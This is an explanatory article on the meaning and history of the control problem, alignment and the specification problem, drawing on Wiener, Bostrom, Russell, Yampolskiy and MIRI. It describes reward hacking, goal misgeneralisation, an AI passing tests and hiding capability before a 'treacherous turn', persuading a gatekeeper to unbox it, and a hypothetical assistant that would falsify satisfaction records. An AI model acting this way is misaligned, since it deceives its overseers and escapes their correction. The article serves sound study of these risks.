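# The control problem, AI alignment and the specification problem: what the terms mean and how they differ

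## What the three terms try to name

The control problem, AI alignment and the specification problem are three names for the difficulty of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do what people want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this difficulty before the names existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that anyone who hands a task to a fast machine should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people really want, not just a lifelike imitation of it.

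Wiener's warning applies only to a machine that people cannot usefully interfere with once it is running, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to gather the data they would need. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces today's alignment research back to Wiener's sentence but quotes only the half about purpose. The other half matters as much, because in Wiener's account a disaster happens only when the purpose is wrong and nobody can step in before the machine has carried it out.

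His examples show both. A factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible, and goes bankrupt with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the plant off at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. In the other example, a machine learns strategy from war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points even though the country is lost, and a switch would not help.

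Wiener also rejected the reassurance, still common, that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. The checkers programs of his day learned from the record of their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that the makers of such machines already lacked fully effective control over them. He also thought that people want a helper that is both clever enough to be useful and always obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

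### Agents, objectives and training

Wiener's machines played board games, whereas the systems at issue now are mostly AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings. A program that only answers questions barely qualifies, but the same program would qualify if it were connected to an email account and a payment system and left to work through a task on its own.

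An agent needs an objective, which states what it should achieve in a form a machine can use. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, the objective is a reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this function as a rule that gives the agent a number for every combination of a state of the world and an action. It is written R(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action. The agent does well if its actions earn high numbers over time. The function doesn't include reasons for these numbers, so something silly counts as good by the agent's only standard if the function gives it a high number.

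Training turns the objective into behaviour. Developers repeatedly adjust a modern AI model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, to improve its outputs, rather than writing out what it should do in each case. Bengio and colleagues divide this work into stages. Pre-training on vast amounts of text, images and other data gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from people's judgements of the outputs or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A user types in a goal in ordinary language only after these stages are complete.

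So a present-day agent gets its purpose from at least two places, its developer's training reward and its user's instructions. Wiener's picture of a purpose "put into" a machine fits a factory controller better than a trained model, because a developer who trains a model scores its behaviour and hopes that the right goal forms. Whether the scoring was right and whether the right goal formed are separate questions, and much of the disagreement over terms comes from confusing them.

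The scoring is itself a problem because people can seldom measure what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how training methods reduce complex human values to as little as a single score or a pass-or-fail check. When a model earns a high proxy reward by bypassing or damaging what the proxy stood for, researchers call it reward hacking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell a well-known case from 2016, in which OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system scored highly by circling round the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

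### The operator and the agent

Economists and lawyers had studied a human version of this problem for decades. When one person delegates work to another, as an owner does to a manager, the second person may not do what the first one wants. Economists call the party who delegates the "principal". With AI systems, the plainer word is "operator", meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the system should act.

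In theory, a perfect contract would solve this problem by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, as a perfect reward function would for a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can hardly ever write such a contract. When a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, both parties assume that the seller need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas, but neither condition is written down. Designers of reward functions face the same limits. They cannot think of every situation, they find it too expensive to cover the ones they do think of, and they do not know how to express some of what they care about as a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

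Human contracts work anyway, because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build machines that could draw on the same background. They wrote in 2018, and today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, probably understand the point about rotten peas without being told. That eases the problem of machines taking instructions too literally. It helps less when a reward in post-training measures the wrong thing, since a model can understand what people meant and still have learned to maximize the score.

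Unlike an employee, who needs a reason to set aside her own wishes, a machine has no prior wishes, and in principle its goal is the one its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this difference only "seemingly" critical. Once the reward differs from what people value, the machine earns a high reward at their expense, which recreates the conflict of interest.

An agent with exactly the principal's goals may still do something the principal does not want, because one of them knows things the other does not. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes this point from economics. He therefore defines the alignment problem by two possible sources, a wrong objective or unequal information, either of which is enough to cause it.

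### An assistant for support tickets

Suppose a company sells kitchen appliances online. Customers write in about late parcels, double charges and faulty toasters, and each message becomes a ticket in a queue. The company sets up a general-purpose model from an AI developer as an agent. This assistant reads tickets, looks up orders, writes to customers, issues small refunds, and either closes tickets or passes them to human staff. Arrangements like this are ordinary, and Bengio and colleagues use a customer-service chatbot that one company built on another company's model to illustrate how AI systems reach the public.

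The company is the operator. The assistant affects the customers but does not act on their behalf, and the developer that trained the underlying model may never see a ticket. The company wants its customers' problems solved, but closed tickets are easier to count.

A bad instruction can lead to bad results even when an AI assistant does exactly what it was asked. For example, a manager might tell the assistant to get the support queue down and score it on tickets closed. The assistant closes tickets by sending customers a polite letter and no help, and some of them write in again, which creates more tickets to close.

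Now suppose the manager sets a sound objective, under which a ticket counts only when a member of staff has checked that the problem is really solved. But in every training ticket, the customers whose problems were solved also wrote back to say thank you, and the assistant learned the goal of getting thanked. Nobody could have told the two goals apart on those tickets. Then a customer asks for a new plug for a toaster that has a dangerous fault. The assistant should tell the customer to stop using the toaster and send it back, but it posts a new plug because that earns thanks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but is not the intended one, and then pursues it in a new situation.

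An assistant with the right goal can still get the facts wrong. Suppose a customer has ordered the same kettle twice by mistake and writes "please cancel my order". The assistant, trying to help, cancels both. LaCroix's point about information applies here. Only the customer knew which order she meant, and giving the assistant a better objective would not have changed that.

In the remaining case, nothing goes wrong at first. This assistant's goal is a high satisfaction score, not helping customers, and it would rewrite the satisfaction records if it could. But the company has given it no power to edit them, has set a low limit on refunds and has a person approve anything unusual. These restrictions leave honest work as the only way to get a high score, so the assistant works honestly, and its record may look just like that of an assistant whose goal is to help customers. Problems start when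 somebody widens its permissions to save time, because it can then get the score dishonestly.

"Wants" and "cares" are shorthand here for whatever goal best explains what the system does, whether or not the assistant has feelings. The cases can overlap. The assistant that is after the score may have picked up its goal in the same way as the one that is after thanks, but only restrictions prevent its goal from causing damage. The cases are worth separating because they need different fixes. The manager can rewrite a bad instruction in an afternoon. A goal instilled by training calls for different training, and the company first has to notice the goal. In the case of the cancelled kettles, it would help if the assistant asked a question before acting. Where only restrictions prevent the damage, the priority is to keep them in place.

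### Which failure each term puts first

The control problem is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the problem of ensuring, by whatever means, that a highly capable AI does not act against those who build it. It is mainly about cases like the assistant that only restrictions hold back. Alignment is mainly about the goal an assistant actually has, as with the one that learned to seek thanks. The researcher Paul Christiano uses the term in a narrow sense, in which an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what its operator wants. The assistant that cancelled both kettles counts as aligned in this sense. The specification problem is mainly about the manager's instruction and the score behind it.

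AI safety is the umbrella term for work on preventing harm from AI systems, but researchers disagree about which harms it covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for the widest reading, under which the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. It also shows that many researchers in practice reserve the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, treats AI safety as a branch of machine learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour. Suppose the company orders its support assistant to stall customers who are owed refunds, and the assistant obeys. Its behaviour is intended, but it still harms the customers. Research on preventing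 that harm counts as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but not under a strict reading of Rudner and Toner's.

The short descriptions of the three narrower terms are no more stable, because authors draw the lines in different places. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives "control problem" a narrow sense, how humans can stay in control of a superintelligent system, and a wide one, how to make sure that an AI system turns out well by human standards. It notes that the wide sense is sometimes called value alignment. In the glossary of *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) define the control problem as the fact that it is really hard to get an AI system to do what we want, and alignment as the degree to which a system does what we want. Under these definitions, the control problem is the difficulty of alignment and does not involve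 restrictions. They warn that different communities use many of these words differently and contest the definitions.

The meaning of "specification" also varies, even within one series of briefings. CSET's paper on specification defines it as the task of conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do. The overview in the same series describes it as ensuring that the system's behaviour aligns with the designer's intentions, which is close to what other authors mean by alignment as a whole. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats specification as only one part of alignment, alongside a "generalization problem", in which systems learn something other than what their designers correctly specified. By the wording of CSET's overview, the assistant that posted the plug is an example of a specification failure, because its behaviour departed from what its designers intended. *The AI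 Risk Spectrum* would class it as a generalisation failure, because the designers had specified the right behaviour.

Authors also disagree about the cancelled kettles. Großmann separates two uses of "misalignment", one for a departure from a target set in advance and another for any behaviour that turns out to do harm. If the target was to try to help, the kettle assistant was misaligned only in the second sense. A reader who sees only that the assistant "is misaligned" cannot tell which sense the writer means, so any definition of the three terms has to be attributed to its author.

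## The control problem

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that a machine that surpassed humans in general intelligence could become so powerful that humanity's fate would depend on it, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. His preface defines the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". Chapter 9 states the problem more precisely, using the economists' model of a principal who delegates work to an agent.

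### Two problems of delegation

Bostrom's first principal-agent problem is that the developers of an AI project (the agents) may have different aims from its sponsor (the principal), which could be anyone from a single individual to humanity as a whole. In a note, he gives an example with several layers of delegation. Voters elect a candidate who promises to build a certain kind of superintelligence, she instructs a government department, the department hires laboratories, and a technician changes the code so that the system serves the technician instead of humanity. Organisations already guard against disloyal staff with measures such as background checks and independent auditors. These cost money and slow the work down, so a project that thinks it is in a close race may skimp on them.

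In the second principal-agent problem, the project is the principal and the superintelligence is the agent. The project has to ensure that the system it is building will not harm the project's interests. Bostrom expects this problem to cause trouble mainly once the system is in operation, and he thinks it needs new techniques.

Summaries of the chapter differ on whether "control problem" means both of these problems or only the second. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group, includes both, while John Danaher's summary for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, uses the term only for the second. The book supports both readings. On page 127, Bostrom asks how a sponsor can ensure that a project produces a superintelligence that would realise the sponsor's goals, and he divides "this control problem" into the two parts. But he opens the chapter by identifying the control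 problem with the "unique principal–agent problem" that comes with creating a superintelligent agent, and a box on page 128 uses the term for the second problem alone. The narrower reading fits the chapter better because every method Bostrom goes on to discuss acts on the AI rather than the developers.

On either reading, the control problem as defined is about protecting the people behind the project. The question on page 127 is about the sponsor's goals, and the second problem is about the project's interests. This makes no difference if the sponsor is humanity as a whole, but a dictator who sponsored a superintelligence that faithfully served him would have solved the control problem as chapter 9 states it. Bostrom warns in the next chapter that even a machine that only answers questions could give its operator immense and perhaps illegitimate power. The title of his later talk, *Interactions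 Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), presents governance as a separate problem.

### Why good behaviour under observation is not enough

Engineers usually test a new technology in the laboratory, try it on a small scale and then release it gradually. Bostrom argues that this procedure would not work for a superintelligence. If an AI were clever enough and had goals its makers would reject, it would realise that it could achieve those goals only if its makers let it out of the test environment. It would therefore behave well during the tests, as an AI with good goals would, and its makers could not tell from the results which kind they had built. It might even fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. Once it was too strong for humans to stop, it would act on its real goals, a change that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

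The support assistant that pursues a high satisfaction score is a milder case of the same thing, though it need not have planned anything, whereas Bostrom's AI understands that its restrictions are temporary and waits for them to end.

An AI can make a treacherous turn even if its earlier good behaviour involved no pretence. Suppose that its goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, so it does both, and the sponsor is delighted. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal more reliably.

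Bostrom also describes a scenario in which self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and a whole industry concludes from years of sound data that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion holds only until a machine can plan around its overseers.

Testing is still useful. If an AI misbehaves during development, something is clearly wrong with it, and Bostrom keeps behavioural tests as one of several safety measures. Good behaviour is weak evidence only to the extent that the system can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it, so it is stronger evidence about a simple program than about a capable planner. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals, so Bostrom insists that the method of control must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

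### Limiting what the AI can do

Bostrom divides the possible methods into capability control, which limits what the AI can do regardless of its goals, and motivation selection, which shapes those goals.

The simplest kind of capability control is boxing, which confines the AI so that it can affect the outside world only through approved channels. The company boxes its support assistant in a small way by not letting it edit satisfaction records. Bostrom describes a much stricter box, with no robot arms or internet connection. A metal mesh surrounds the hardware to block radio waves, which a computer can send out just by moving electrons around its circuits. In 1975 Steven Dompier used this effect to play music from an Altair 8800, an early microcomputer, through a nearby transistor radio.

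People are a weaker point than the hardware. In an informal experiment that Bostrom cites, one person played the AI and had two hours to persuade another, by text alone, to let it out of the box. The person playing the AI succeeded in three of five games. Five games are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the other players knew their only task was to refuse. Completely isolating the AI would remove the risk but make the AI useless.

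Incentive methods arrange an AI's surroundings so that cooperating is the best way to pursue the goals it already has. Bostrom's example is a rich charitable foundation, which obeys the law partly because the authorities could otherwise fine it or shut it down. *Superintelligence 13* reports the economist Robin Hanson's view that shared institutions matter more than whether AIs have the right values, since institutions are also why people trust their neighbours. Bostrom objects that legal penalties work only under a balance of power, so they would not restrain an AI that had become stronger than everybody else.

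He also describes a scheme for an AI whose goal is to obtain secret strings of numbers that only the project can hand out. If the most satisfaction the AI could ever get is 1, the first string provides 0.99, the second provides 99% of what is left, or 0.0099, and so on. If rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing the next string and cooperating carries a 1% risk, rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or 0.9802, even if it secures every later string. Cooperating is worth more, because the first string alone contributes 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, and the second adds nearly 0.01.

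The arithmetic holds only if the AI trusts people to deliver the promised reward, and it may reasonably worry that they will change their minds or become unable to deliver it. People must also be able to tell whether the AI has served their interests. The scheme mixes the two classes, because someone must first make the AI want the strings.

Stunting means weakening the AI itself, for example by running it on slow hardware or withholding information from it. If its makers stunt it too much, they have "just another piece of dumb software", and if they stunt it too little, it may find a way to make itself more intelligent. Withholding information is also hard, because an AI that had only facts about peptide chemistry could still work out a good deal about the instruments chemists use and the society that built them.

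A tripwire is a test, often a hidden one, that shuts the system down if it finds signs of danger. Tripwires can monitor the AI's behaviour, the growth of its abilities or its internal processes. Bostrom suggests fitting a fake internet port to a machine that is not supposed to want internet access, and connecting the port to an off switch. The company could likewise plant a dummy link that appears to let the assistant edit its satisfaction scores. A shutdown may not make anyone safer, however, if impatient managers simply switch the system back on.

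### Shaping what the AI wants

Direct specification means writing down the rules or values that the AI should follow. The best-known example is the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes a superintelligent robot that obeys this law by putting everybody into an artificial coma. A more careful definition of harm would rule out the comas, but Bostrom shows that it would raise more questions, such as how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many, and whether stopping a sadist harms the sadist. Human laws work despite such gaps because judges and juries apply common sense and can revise a bad rule, but the rules for a superintelligence might have to be right the first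 time.

Domesticity means giving the AI modest goals. An example is an "oracle", a machine whose only goals are to answer questions truthfully and to otherwise change the world as little as possible. The second goal is essential because without it, an AI designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might turn the Solar System into a giant computer. To specify that goal, the designers would have to define "as little as possible" in a way that matched human ideas of what counts as a large or small effect.

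Indirect normativity, which Bostrom considers very important, gives the AI a procedure for finding the right standard. The AI might aim, for instance, at whatever people would have wished it to achieve if they had thought about the matter long and hard. The AI would then do much of the difficult thinking. The designers could still make a mistake in the procedure, and even a small one could have very large effects.

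Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human being's, and makes it more intelligent. One way would be to copy a human brain into a computer and enhance the copy. Augmentation can't help developers who build an AI from scratch. It also isn't clearly safe, because human motives may not survive the process intact, and some people's motives are bad to begin with.

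All four methods are answers to the control problem. A project that gave a superintelligence the right values would have solved it, even without a box or tripwires. The chapter therefore treats shaping an AI's values as one way of controlling it, whereas people now contrast "control" with "alignment". In an interview with Martin Ford, Bostrom spoke of "the control or alignment problem" as a single problem. Christiano also used "control" broadly before he switched to "alignment".

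Shaping values may be the most important method of control. A diagram of the book's reasoning, *TheCentralArgument Map*, presents motivation selection as the only method with a chance of preventing a takeover. One reason, given in *Superintelligence 13*, is that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay the problem, because somebody less careful will eventually build an AI without them. Bostrom is less categorical in chapter 9, where he recommends combining methods but warns developers to design each one as if it had to work alone, because several flawed methods can still fail together.

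### Russell's machines that defer

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. His question is about control by humanity, not by an AI's sponsor. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) explains that Russell is worried about powerful AI that people cannot control because its makers developed it poorly and tested it too little, not about machines becoming conscious and deciding to hurt people. Wladawsky-Berger compares this danger to the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

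Russell blames what he calls the standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Designers can rarely state an objective completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuit of a wrong one. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective, and he expects this uncertainty to make them more "controllable, and deferential". *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for such machines. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

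A simple calculation shows why uncertainty leads to deference. Suppose the support assistant is considering an unusually large refund. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the company would approve, in which case the refund is worth 10 to the company, and a 20% chance that the refund would be a mistake that loses the company 20. If the assistant issues the refund at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it does nothing, the value is zero. If it asks a manager who will allow the refund only when it is right, the manager blocks any mistake and the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. An assistant that cares about the company's preferences will therefore ask. By the same reasoning, it has a motive to let the manager stop it, because it can learn something about what the company wants from the manager's decision.

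The result assumes that the manager judges well and that the assistant remains unsure of the company's preferences. If managers often refuse good refunds or approve bad ones, asking is worth less, and a confident assistant may do better by ignoring them. If the assistant became certain of the company's preferences, rightly or wrongly, it would have nothing to gain by asking. Bostrom had raised a similar difficulty in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that an AI devoted to human interests might be making a mistake if it let people shut it down, especially once it had good reason to trust its own judgement. Russell's proposal therefore works best while the machine is still quite unsure what people want.

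In Bostrom's scheme, Russell's proposal counts as motivation selection. It resembles indirect normativity because the designers give the machine a way to find out what people want, but they hope to get a machine that people can stop and correct. Russell thus uses "control" both for the problem and for a feature he wants the machine to have.

### One command to a self-driving car

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collected more than 30 published definitions of the control problem and related terms. Some require keeping machines strictly under human control. Others require only that an AI do the right thing or share human values, and don't mention control. From these he derived his own definition, in which the problem is how humanity can stay "safely in control" while benefiting from an intelligence greater than its own. This is more demanding than Bostrom's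 definition because it replaces the sponsor with humanity and requires control, safety and benefit together.

Yampolskiy shows how much "in control" can vary by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the words almost literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that a workout would do them good.

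With each step the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. The literal car is the most obedient, but it could get its passenger killed. The car that drives to the gym may well know what is best for the passenger, but Yampolskiy himself says the AI is then in control. The car that finds a rest stop seems a good compromise, but it can guess wrong, for example if the passenger wanted to get out and help at an accident.

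Yampolskiy concludes that the problem has no desirable solution, because people who stay in control can give contradictory or malicious orders, and people lose control if the machine takes over. He adds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human existence is at stake. Much of this argument depends on the word "safely" in his definition. If control has to exclude every harm, including the harms that people order, no arrangement could qualify, and neither could any human government. The argument has little bearing on lesser degrees of control, which he accepts may be possible in some situations. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a later survey that he co-wrote, classifies his proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and as applying under "degenerate conditions", meaning extreme special cases.

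### What engineers mean by controllability

Engineers who design autopilots and thermostats also use "controllability" in a technical sense. Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish state controllability, the ability to control a system's internal condition, from output controllability, the ability to control its output. In the standard textbook sense, a system is state controllable if inputs can take it from any internal condition to any other in a finite time.

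The state of a simplified car consists of its position and its speed. Each second the car moves forward by its current speed, and then the driver changes the speed by any amount. A driver who starts at rest can travel 3 metres and stop by adding 3 to the speed in the first second and subtracting 3 in the next. Starting from rest at position 0, the driver can reach any position p with any speed v by changing the speed first by p and then by v − p. One input is therefore enough to control both parts of the state. A driver who cared only about the car's position would need only output controllability.

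This definition doesn't require a rebellious machine or a view about where the car should go. Even so, Chong, a control engineer whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought the AI problem belonged to his field. He called it the problem of "controlling controllers", because an AI itself steers other things, and considered it not so different in principle from textbook problems.

The engineers' distinction helps describe the assistant whose goal is a high satisfaction score. While the restrictions last, the company can control the assistant's output, so the assistant does honest work. But its goal is part of its internal state, which the company has not changed and may not be able to see. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that people who want control usually aim for output controllability, but that this is not enough for safety because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

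More recently, researchers have used "AI control" more narrowly, for safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI is misaligned. This sense is close to Bostrom's capability control and leaves out motivation selection, so someone working on "AI control" today may be working on only part of Bostrom's control problem. Official reports use "loss of control" for the outcome that such safeguards should prevent.

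### Objections to the word

Some critics think that people who worry about control are imagining an enemy. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, regards badly behaved AI as an ordinary engineering problem. He expects people to change an AI's algorithms if they regret its decisions, and he finds it very hard to imagine how the AI would lock them out. Those who worry about control answer that an AI needn't be malicious to be a problem. The Future of Life Institute points out that an AI that manipulates people would still be running the code they gave it, with no "ghost in the machine". It quotes Russell, who says that the main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness". An AI that is very good at pursuing a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that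 goal.

This reply addresses the charge of malice but not Kelly's other point. He doubts that an AI would ever be in a position to resist, and having a reason to resist would not put it in one. That disagreement is about how capable AI systems will become and how much access people will give them, so a gentler word than "control" would not resolve it.

Another objection is that control is a form of domination. One member of the reading group, responding to talk of partnership with AI, asked whether people also think about how to control their partners. A Danish master's thesis, *Superintelligens eksistentialistisk katastrofe og kontrolproblemet*, examines which solutions to the control problem would still allow a superintelligence to develop into a moral agent. A defender of Bostrom could reply that motivation selection doesn't force anything on the AI, because the AI does what it wants.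 The critic could answer that choosing what another mind will want is a deeper form of domination than locking it in a room. Bostrom does take the moral status of machines seriously, and he warns of "mind crime", in which an AI creates and destroys conscious simulated minds in vast numbers. But his definition of the control problem covers only the project's interests, so it doesn't address what people would owe to an AI that had interests of its own. The objection is much weaker if AI systems have no interests.

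The word "control" also leaves open which goals are good. Another member of the reading group, a political scientist, complained that people who discuss control keep saying "we" and "us", as if politics did not always include "them". In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates technical failure, in which an AI does not work as its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. A project could control its AI perfectly and still fail philosophically.

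Some researchers see an advantage in leaving open which values to give the machine. They want to solve the technical problem first and let people decide on the values later. This plan assumes that people will still be able to decide together. Bostrom's account gives a reason to doubt that, because he thinks the first superintelligence might gain enough power to shape the whole future. If it did, the values would be those of whoever controlled it at the time.

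## Alignment: how the word was adopted and its broad and narrow meanings

Between 2014 and 2018, many researchers who had called their subject "Friendly AI" or "the control problem" began to call it "alignment". They never agreed on what the word covered. Some used it for the whole technical job of getting good results from very capable AI systems, and others only for the part that concerns what a system is trying to do. Both uses survive, sometimes in the same person's writing.

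### From "Friendly AI" to "value alignment"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, previously used the name "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's research communications, recalled years later that MIRI meant the name to cover the full technical problem of making a powerful AI safe and getting it to aim at a chosen task. But "friendly" made the problem sound as if it were only about giving machines nice values. Bensinger recalled that MIRI wanted a more neutral word and coordinated with Russell to introduce "AI alignment".

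Bensinger also recalls that the coordination failed. Russell, and later Christiano, had a different idea of what the word should mean, and MIRI didn't get its idea across to Russell. The result was "a messy patchwork of different definitions". This is one participant's memory, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same online discussions, supports part of it. Dai remembers MIRI replacing "Friendliness" with "alignment", apparently as an exact synonym, and says the older term had included the problem of better understanding what people value.

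Russell used the word in public in November 2014, in a reply to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Lanier had argued on the website Edge that fears of a machine takeover recreate old religious ideas in technical terms. Bostrom's institute at Oxford, FHI, republished the main passages of Russell's reply. Russell wrote that a machine's objective may not be perfectly aligned with human values, which are at best very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it do its task. He wanted the field to aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence, and he called the difficulty the value alignment problem.

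Russell also gave a mathematical reason why a gap in an objective can matter so much. Suppose an outcome depends on n variables but the objective includes only k of them. A system that optimises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, suppose the support assistant divides eight hours a day between closing tickets and checking that customers' problems are really solved. If it spends x hours on closing and y hours on checking, then x + y = 8. A score that rises with x and ignores y is highest when x is 8 and y is 0, so the assistant never checks anything. The score doesn't penalise checking, but checking takes time that the assistant could use to close tickets. This doesn't happen with every omitted variable, because a system has no reason to push a variable to an extreme if it doesn't compete with the ones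 in the objective.

In a separate essay for Edge, Russell distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. A machine can be superb at maximising its objective and still do something that any ordinary person would think stupid. AI researchers, like economists, had treated the objective as supplied by somebody else, so they blamed bad decisions on the objective rather than the machine. Russell pointed out that people wouldn't accept this excuse from one another.

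Russell suggested that machines could learn human values through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out a reward function by watching somebody who seems to be acting on it. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot learns to help people get what they value without coming to want coffee itself, so a machine's values can be "aligned" with its owner's even if it doesn't share the owner's tastes. Russell didn't think this would be easy, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values differ from place to place. He hoped that a cautious machine that started out very uncertain about human values would talk to people at length before doing anything serious. He develops the same idea in *Human Compatible*, which describes machines that defer to people.

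The phrase caught on quickly. Quanta Magazine's 2015 interview with Russell, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, opens with a question about what "provably aligned" means. MIRI's talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses Russell's reply to Lanier to state the problem. An essay on BBVA OpenMind describes a failure of value alignment as giving machines, perhaps by accident, objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own", and supports the point with Wiener's sentence about purpose. In this sense, "alignment" means a match between a machine's objective and what people value.

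### What MIRI meant by "aligned"

MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), uses the word slightly differently, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Soares and Fallenstein add in a footnote that "sentient beings" might be more careful than "human", because they wouldn't want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

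Soares and Fallenstein's definition requires both that the goals be good and that the system pursue them reliably, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Much of the agenda is about reliability alone, because they thought it offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately. A researcher could make progress on it without knowing which goals are beneficial.

The agenda has a report number from 2014 but cites papers from 2015, so we can't tell from its wording whether MIRI or Russell used the word first. A forum post on the word's history, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces it to Russell's essay of November 2014. According to the post, Bensinger picked up the word from Russell, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Christiano also believed that Russell had chosen it. Bensinger, however, remembers a joint decision.

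In MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) changed the aim from alignment with human interests in general to making the behaviour of learning systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". They probably didn't mean to exclude everyone else, because they also want these systems to pose no risk to society at large. But the new wording doesn't rule out a system that serves its operators while harming the public.

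Taylor and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of stating a goal with a team that asks a machine for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies. It might reject a plan to spread robotic laboratories everywhere, which would run experiments quickly but do great damage to the biosphere. Taylor and colleagues try both to make the intended goal easier to state, which MIRI calls value specification, and to design systems that avoid large side effects even if the stated goal is somewhat wrong.

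The second approach doesn't require the machine to have the right goal. One of its topics, "mild optimization", concerns systems that stop once they have achieved a goal pretty well, instead of using more resources to get the highest possible score. Such a machine might never fill the world with laboratories, even if its goal didn't protect the biosphere. MIRI therefore used "alignment" for some work that makes a machine safer without improving its values.

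### Christiano's switch from "control"

Christiano started using the word later than MIRI did. In February 2016, the page for *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* described it as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems. That November, his post *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016) compared the available names. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, he still preferred "AI control" as the name for a problem of middling breadth, how to keep AI systems from pursuing the wrong goal competently. He later explained that at the time he used "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of building AI systems that share human preferences or values, including the work of finding out what those are.

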